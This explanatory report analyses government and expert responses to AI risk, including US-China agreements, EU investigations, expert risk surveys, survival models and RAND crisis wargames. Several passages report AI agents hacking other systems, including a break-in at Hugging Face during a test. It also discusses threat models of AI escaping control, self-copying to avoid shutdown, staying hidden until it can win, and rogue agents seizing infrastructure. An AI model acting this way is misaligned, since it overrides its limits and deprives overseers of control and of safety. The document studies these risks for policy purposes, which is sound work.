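In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". A little later he said only that a person should be involved before either country starts a "major military operation".

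The first version would cover a drone that chooses its own target. The second might allow that drone to act alone if a person had ordered the operation it was part of. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Even the stricter version would be hard to check from outside, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

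| | In both governments' statements on AI in September | What Bessent added in November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue | The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits | They will compare ways of testing advanced models |
| Incident channel | They will set one up | They will use it to warn each other of serious incidents |
| Humans in military decisions | Nothing | The two presidents agreed on this in Shenzhen |

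The last item has a precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The understanding Bessent described would cover far more weapons, but less of it would be in writing.

The rivalry continued throughout the dialogue. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he saw no conflict between this and the military understanding. There may be none, since two countries can race to build AI and still agree not to let it start a war, but neither has agreed to slow down.

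### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official language about extinction in November came from China. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a November post on LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

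The essay matters because many American arguments against slowing down assume that Beijing doesn't believe in the danger. If China's leaders do fear losing control of AI, they have their own reason to restrain it, and an agreement would require less trust. But a country that is behind in AI could also use such an essay to encourage the leading country to slow down, and an article in a party journal isn't binding. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation. Whether the law restricts what Chinese laboratories may build will be a better test of China's intentions.

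### Congress, voters and data centres

After Hubinger's post, Senator Bernie Sanders called on his colleagues to meet about the danger. Axios listed several proposals that Congress was considering in September, including a permanent ban on superintelligence, the Stop Rogue AI Act, the AI Guardrails Act and the Secure AI Development Act. None of them seems to have become law by early December, and the United States still had no compulsory national framework for AI companies. Any bill that has not passed when the newly elected Congress takes over on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

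The Democrats won the midterm elections in November. The new majority can hold hearings, demand documents and decide what comes to a vote. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. AI was one of many issues in the elections, so the result doesn't show that voters want to stop superintelligence.

Data centres may have given the public more influence than any of these bills. People object to the electricity and water the centres use, and a resident who has never heard of misaligned AI can still oppose one at a planning meeting. Reuters reported that when AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, investors worried, among other things, that the Democrats' victory would slow construction.

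This kind of opposition could delay AI even if it isn't aimed at the technology's most serious dangers. If AI companies' computing power would otherwise double every year and opponents blocked a quarter of each year's additions, a tenfold increase would take about 4.1 years instead of 3.3. The extra nine or ten months could be valuable if researchers and governments used them well. But companies can build in another county or country, and a shortage of computers doesn't make AI models safer. Opponents who win concessions on water and electricity prices may also have no further reason to object.

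### A lawsuit and two planned investigations

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

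A court order would be the kind of binding action that was missing from the rest of the year, and it would not require Congress or the president to agree. But the case was only three weeks old in early December. The non-profits have to persuade a judge that laws about business practices can justify stopping an entire line of research, and the companies would certainly appeal a loss. The case could take years, and a victory would not bind developers in China.

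The suit may also unintentionally discourage executives from giving warnings, since those warnings can become evidence against them. That would be a loss, because much of what the public knows about the danger comes from these companies.

The European Commission already has powers that American regulators lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum for one violation of California's law.

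By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month because their agents had hacked other systems. It had not opened them by 5 December.

These investigations would be the most direct official response to the agents' break-ins, but they may fail on legal grounds. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the Act might not apply to a model until its developer decides to sell it. The exemption would then cover tests like the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and internal models like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

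Timing is also a problem. The break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission's new powers took effect, and it would have taken five months to reach a formal investigation, with any penalty coming later. That is quick for a European regulator, but OpenAI had changed its own safety rules long before then.

### Will governments act only after a crisis?

Chatham House, the London research institute, argued before the September summit that a lasting system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. It expects that until then, governments will see more disadvantages in coordinating than in doing nothing. The United States has most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from a treaty. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and training methods. International bodies can't compel either country, and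 AI companies know much more about their systems than regulators do. Chatham House also thinks that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, making it harder to agree when a danger justifies action.

Spending figures support this pessimism. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' investment in 2026 at $527 billion.

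The American and Chinese governments did slightly better than this argument suggests. They agreed in May to hold a dialogue, two months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so they didn't need that incident to start talking. The channel for reporting incidents came after the break-in and looks more like a reaction to it. Neither commitment addresses what Chatham House considers the real obstacles, because neither requires inspections or limits what anyone may build.

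People have compared the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline's history fits Chatham House's argument better. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Eight months later the two governments agreed to install a direct link. In August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

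Kennedy and Khrushchev acted only after the danger became frightening, but their crisis was survivable and they agreed on what had nearly happened. Governments might have neither advantage in an AI crisis. If a misaligned system stays hidden until it can win, humanity may not survive the first unmistakable crisis. After a smaller accident, officials could blame a careless company or a foreign government, and Soares's example of pandemic research shows that even millions of deaths may not lead to a quick restriction. The hotline also did not end the arms race, and the Soviet Union's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986.

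Officials also have very little time to design rules in a crisis, as the hurried ban on Anthropic's models in June showed. The hotline was easier to agree on partly because people had already proposed one before the Cuban missile crisis.

Governments can do similar preparation for AI without resolving their rivalry. They could agree on what counts as an incident, how soon a country must report one, and who answers the call. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a good first case, since it is unclear from the published agreement whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing if the victim had been a Chinese company.

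## Expert estimates and policy games that include a response

Researchers have asked experts to estimate the risks from AI with and without a response, and officials to act out imaginary crises. They use these methods because nobody can rerun 2026 without the export ban, the company slowdowns and the summit to see how much difference they made.

### The same 24 risks, with and without precautions

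Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025, before the official responses of 2026.

The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

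They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep doing what they already do but take no further precautions against AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
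| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident.

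Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

These estimates include catastrophes far smaller than human extinction. A disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, would count. We can't add the percentages together, because one catastrophe could belong under several headings.

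Neither column is a full forecast, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely the mitigations were. Someone who gave the mitigations a 50% chance might average the two figures for dangerous capabilities and get about 17%. That estimate would be too low if governments are least likely to act where AI is most dangerous, which could happen if the danger is hidden.

### Why the drop is hard to interpret

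Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the difference between the two columns as a measure of how well precautions work. The experts may have thought that some risks were easier to reduce, or that work on them had already begun. But a risk that starts high also has more room to fall, and the survey can't separate these explanations. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and competition both fell by about 10 percentage points, for example, which is less than half of the original risk for one and more than half for the other.

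The experts also had different precautions in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the precautions short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would influence the answers without meaning much. One expert could therefore have imagined voluntary testing while another imagined compulsory licences. Nobody rated how well any particular measure would work.

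The large drop for competition needs especially careful reading because the scenario assumes that governments and companies make an effort, and in a race, getting them to do so is most of the problem. An expert could think that a modest agreement would greatly reduce the danger and still doubt that the United States and China would sign one.

The experts considered AI developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks, and users and the general public most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer under competitive pressure has reason both to neglect safety and to lobby for weaker rules. The same pressure could then lead both developers and governments to fail to address the risks.

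The absolute figures may be too high. Some participants had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. If bias raised both columns by the same amount, the differences between them would be unchanged, but we don't know whether it did.

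### Four ways to survive

Most estimates of AI risk start from a story of how humanity dies. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead list four barriers, any one of which could save it:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
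- Oversight: some powerful AI systems would destroy us, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail. The three philosophers count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They would count it as survival if AI governed the world but left people much personal freedom.

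They calculate the risk by multiplying the chances that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. In one of their examples, a person who puts the most hope in a ban gives the four barriers, in order, a 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of holding. The risk is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48%. Without the ban, it would be 68%, so even a ban that will probably fail lowers the risk by about 20 percentage points.

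The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each barrier has a 90% chance of holding, the risk is 0.01%. At 50% it is 6.25%, and at 10% it is 66%. From the first case to the last, each barrier's chance of failing rises by a factor of nine, which raises the risk by a factor of 6,561.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that getting the risk below 5% requires a lot of confidence. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance if the plateaus fail.

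The result depends heavily on the number of barriers and the length of the period considered. If someone who gave every barrier 50% split oversight into oversight by companies and oversight by governments, and gave each of those 50% too, the risk would halve to about 3% without any new evidence. The period is a few thousand years, which makes a ban look much weaker than it would over a few decades. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years but almost no chance of lasting a thousand.

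### When the barriers fail together

People who try this calculation may forget to account for the earlier failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to be competent or careless about AI. A ban, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of succeeding in a competent world and a 20% chance in a careless one. A technical plateau depends on the science, so it has a 50% chance in both.

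| Barrier | Chance of holding, considered alone | Chance of holding once the earlier barriers have failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | 50% | 50% |
| Ban | 50% | 50% |
| Alignment | 50% | 32% |
| Oversight | 50% | 24% |
| Chance that all four fail | 6% | 13% |

If a ban fails, that is evidence that the world is careless, so alignment is also less likely to succeed. If alignment fails too, oversight is only half as likely to work as it seemed at the start. The true risk is about twice the figure in the first column.

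A race between countries could have this effect in practice, since it would weaken the ban, alignment and oversight at once.

The barriers can also interfere with one another, because successful oversight can prevent an accident that would have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues think that a ban might follow from public debate, persuasion by AI systems themselves, or accidents. They imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody feels the need for a ban, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

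They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, because preventing any one accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and the accident itself would do harm. But they want some safety researchers to prepare to use accidents and near-accidents to argue for restrictions. In their view, an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if it can't be blamed on a fault that is easy to fix. AI clearly caused the break-in at Hugging Face, but the damage was small.

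Their historical examples are the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the use of passenger airships, and the Three Mile Island accident, which made it harder to build nuclear power stations in the United States. But aeroplanes were already replacing airships, and American utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before the accident. Cappelen and colleagues also give counterexamples. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill over a million, but governments have not banned cars or most sources of air pollution.

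### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in spring 2023 in which 22 people tried to find out why they disagreed about AI. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community or by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

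| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so the disagreement did not come mainly from misunderstanding.

The Forecasting Research Institute found four long-term disagreements behind the gap. The groups differed on how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. In its summary, the institute doesn't estimate how much of the gap each disagreement explains.

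Disagreement about society's response probably can't explain the whole gap. If both groups put the risk at 20% without a response, and the concerned group expected no useful response, the sceptics would have to believe that society's response would remove 99.4% of the risk. Several smaller disagreements could easily produce the same gap. The concerned group's final estimate was about 167 times the sceptics', which is the result if they differed by a factor of 3.6 on each of the four points.

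The four points are probably connected as well. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects four more centuries of human control has good reason to trust institutions to adapt. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity and the sceptics 30%.

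A reader of the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had missed an important part of the concerned group's case. That group had written that "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely". Cappelen and colleagues instead assume that one working safeguard is enough. If four safeguards each have an independent 80% chance of working, the risk is 0.16% if only one has to work and 59% if all four do. People who agree on how reliable each safeguard is can therefore still disagree enormously about the danger.

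The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer to agreement. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap of nearly 23 percentage points by only about 1.2. The sceptics said that such demonstrations would change their views more than theory did. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence of the kind they wanted, although escaping from a test doesn't show that an AI can survive on its own.

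Another reader thought that a long argument is probably wrong if it can't persuade people chosen for their forecasting records. That is a reasonable starting point, but those people earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a few years. We don't know how well they can forecast events as late as 2100.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of the study, but its forecasts still date from 2023. The 2026 Delphi figures can't serve as an update, because they concern smaller catastrophes and don't compare a concerned group with a sceptical one.

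### Officials in an imaginary crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, instead asks people to act out a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one game in spring 2025. The 50 players acted as members of a White House committee advising the president. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

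In the first half, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the committee learns that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

The players did react, but much of what they wanted to do depended on who had attacked. They wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan if it was China, and to get China's help locking down networks if it was a rogue AI. That help would be very hard to get during a mobilisation. When they feared more attacks were coming, they favoured more aggressive action even though they were unsure who was to blame. They also identified measures that would help in every case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres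 that might be infected.

Once all four groups knew that AI was responsible, they wanted to attack it but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. Players in two games discussed how to guide the public. Some thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. In every game, at least some players wanted to develop more AI for cyberdefence.

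Hugging Face has since had the same trouble with attribution as the players, when it did not at first know whose AI had broken into its computers. All four groups also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, much like the incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026.

Smith and colleagues expect US government policy on advanced AI to develop mainly through crises rather than in advance. They designed the games because of this expectation, so the games can't count as evidence for it.

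RAND has used the same format for other dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-designed virus, which causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which Buterin also recommends. They were less sure whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

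### Games about an AI race

RAND's players are all on the same side, but in Intelligence Rising, another series of games, players act as rival AI companies and as the American and Chinese governments. Its organisers had run 43 games by 2024. Players typically tried to get as many researchers and chips, and as much data, as they could. In the games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and made the world less stable. Running the games made the organisers more worried that a race could lead to a direct military conflict.

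American companies and political leaders in these games often clashed over autonomous weapons but reached agreements. The real dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon went much worse. One case can't refute a pattern from dozens of games, but it is a reason not to assume that officials will bargain as smoothly as players do.

The AI Futures Project's roughly 25 games helped shape *AI 2027*, so the scenario gets no independent support from resembling them.

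### Why players are poor substitutes for governments

Players in these games know that the subject is AI. This is partly why Smith and colleagues' players considered a rogue AI in the first half, whereas a real committee might spend weeks investigating China or a criminal gang. Real officials also have to deal with lobbyists, courts, elections and other emergencies. They face the consequences of a false alarm, while a player who shuts down the power grid does not, because the game ends within hours.

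Some of these differences favor real governments over players. Real officials have large staffs and can consult experts overnight. The export ban of June 2026 came within about a day, although switching off one company's models is easier than stopping agents that have already spread around the world.

The small number of games is another problem. If half of all comparable groups would ask for a back channel to China, four groups chosen at random would all ask for one about 6% of the time. RAND's groups weren't random, since its staff invited people interested in AI policy or national security. By October 2025 RAND had published results for only a few scenarios, but the series has grown quickly. Rich Girven, who works on it, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in one year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. More runs give a better idea of what players do, but not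 of whether governments would do the same.

Another limitation of RAND's format is that its designers write the second half of each story in advance, so the AI agents spread regardless of what the committee decides in the first half. The games can therefore show how a committee would want to respond, but not whether that response would work.

Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the games seem useful for that. The players found they lacked a list of the infrastructure most at risk, a way to shut down selected machines, and communications they could trust if an AI had compromised the telephone network. A government can start to fill these gaps without knowing how likely the scenario is.

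Smith and colleagues also plan to repeat the Robot Insurgency game with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. If only the groups with that tool stopped preparing to fight China, RAND would learn something about the value of fast attribution. To estimate how much danger fast attribution removes, the designers would also have to let the players' choices change what the AI does.
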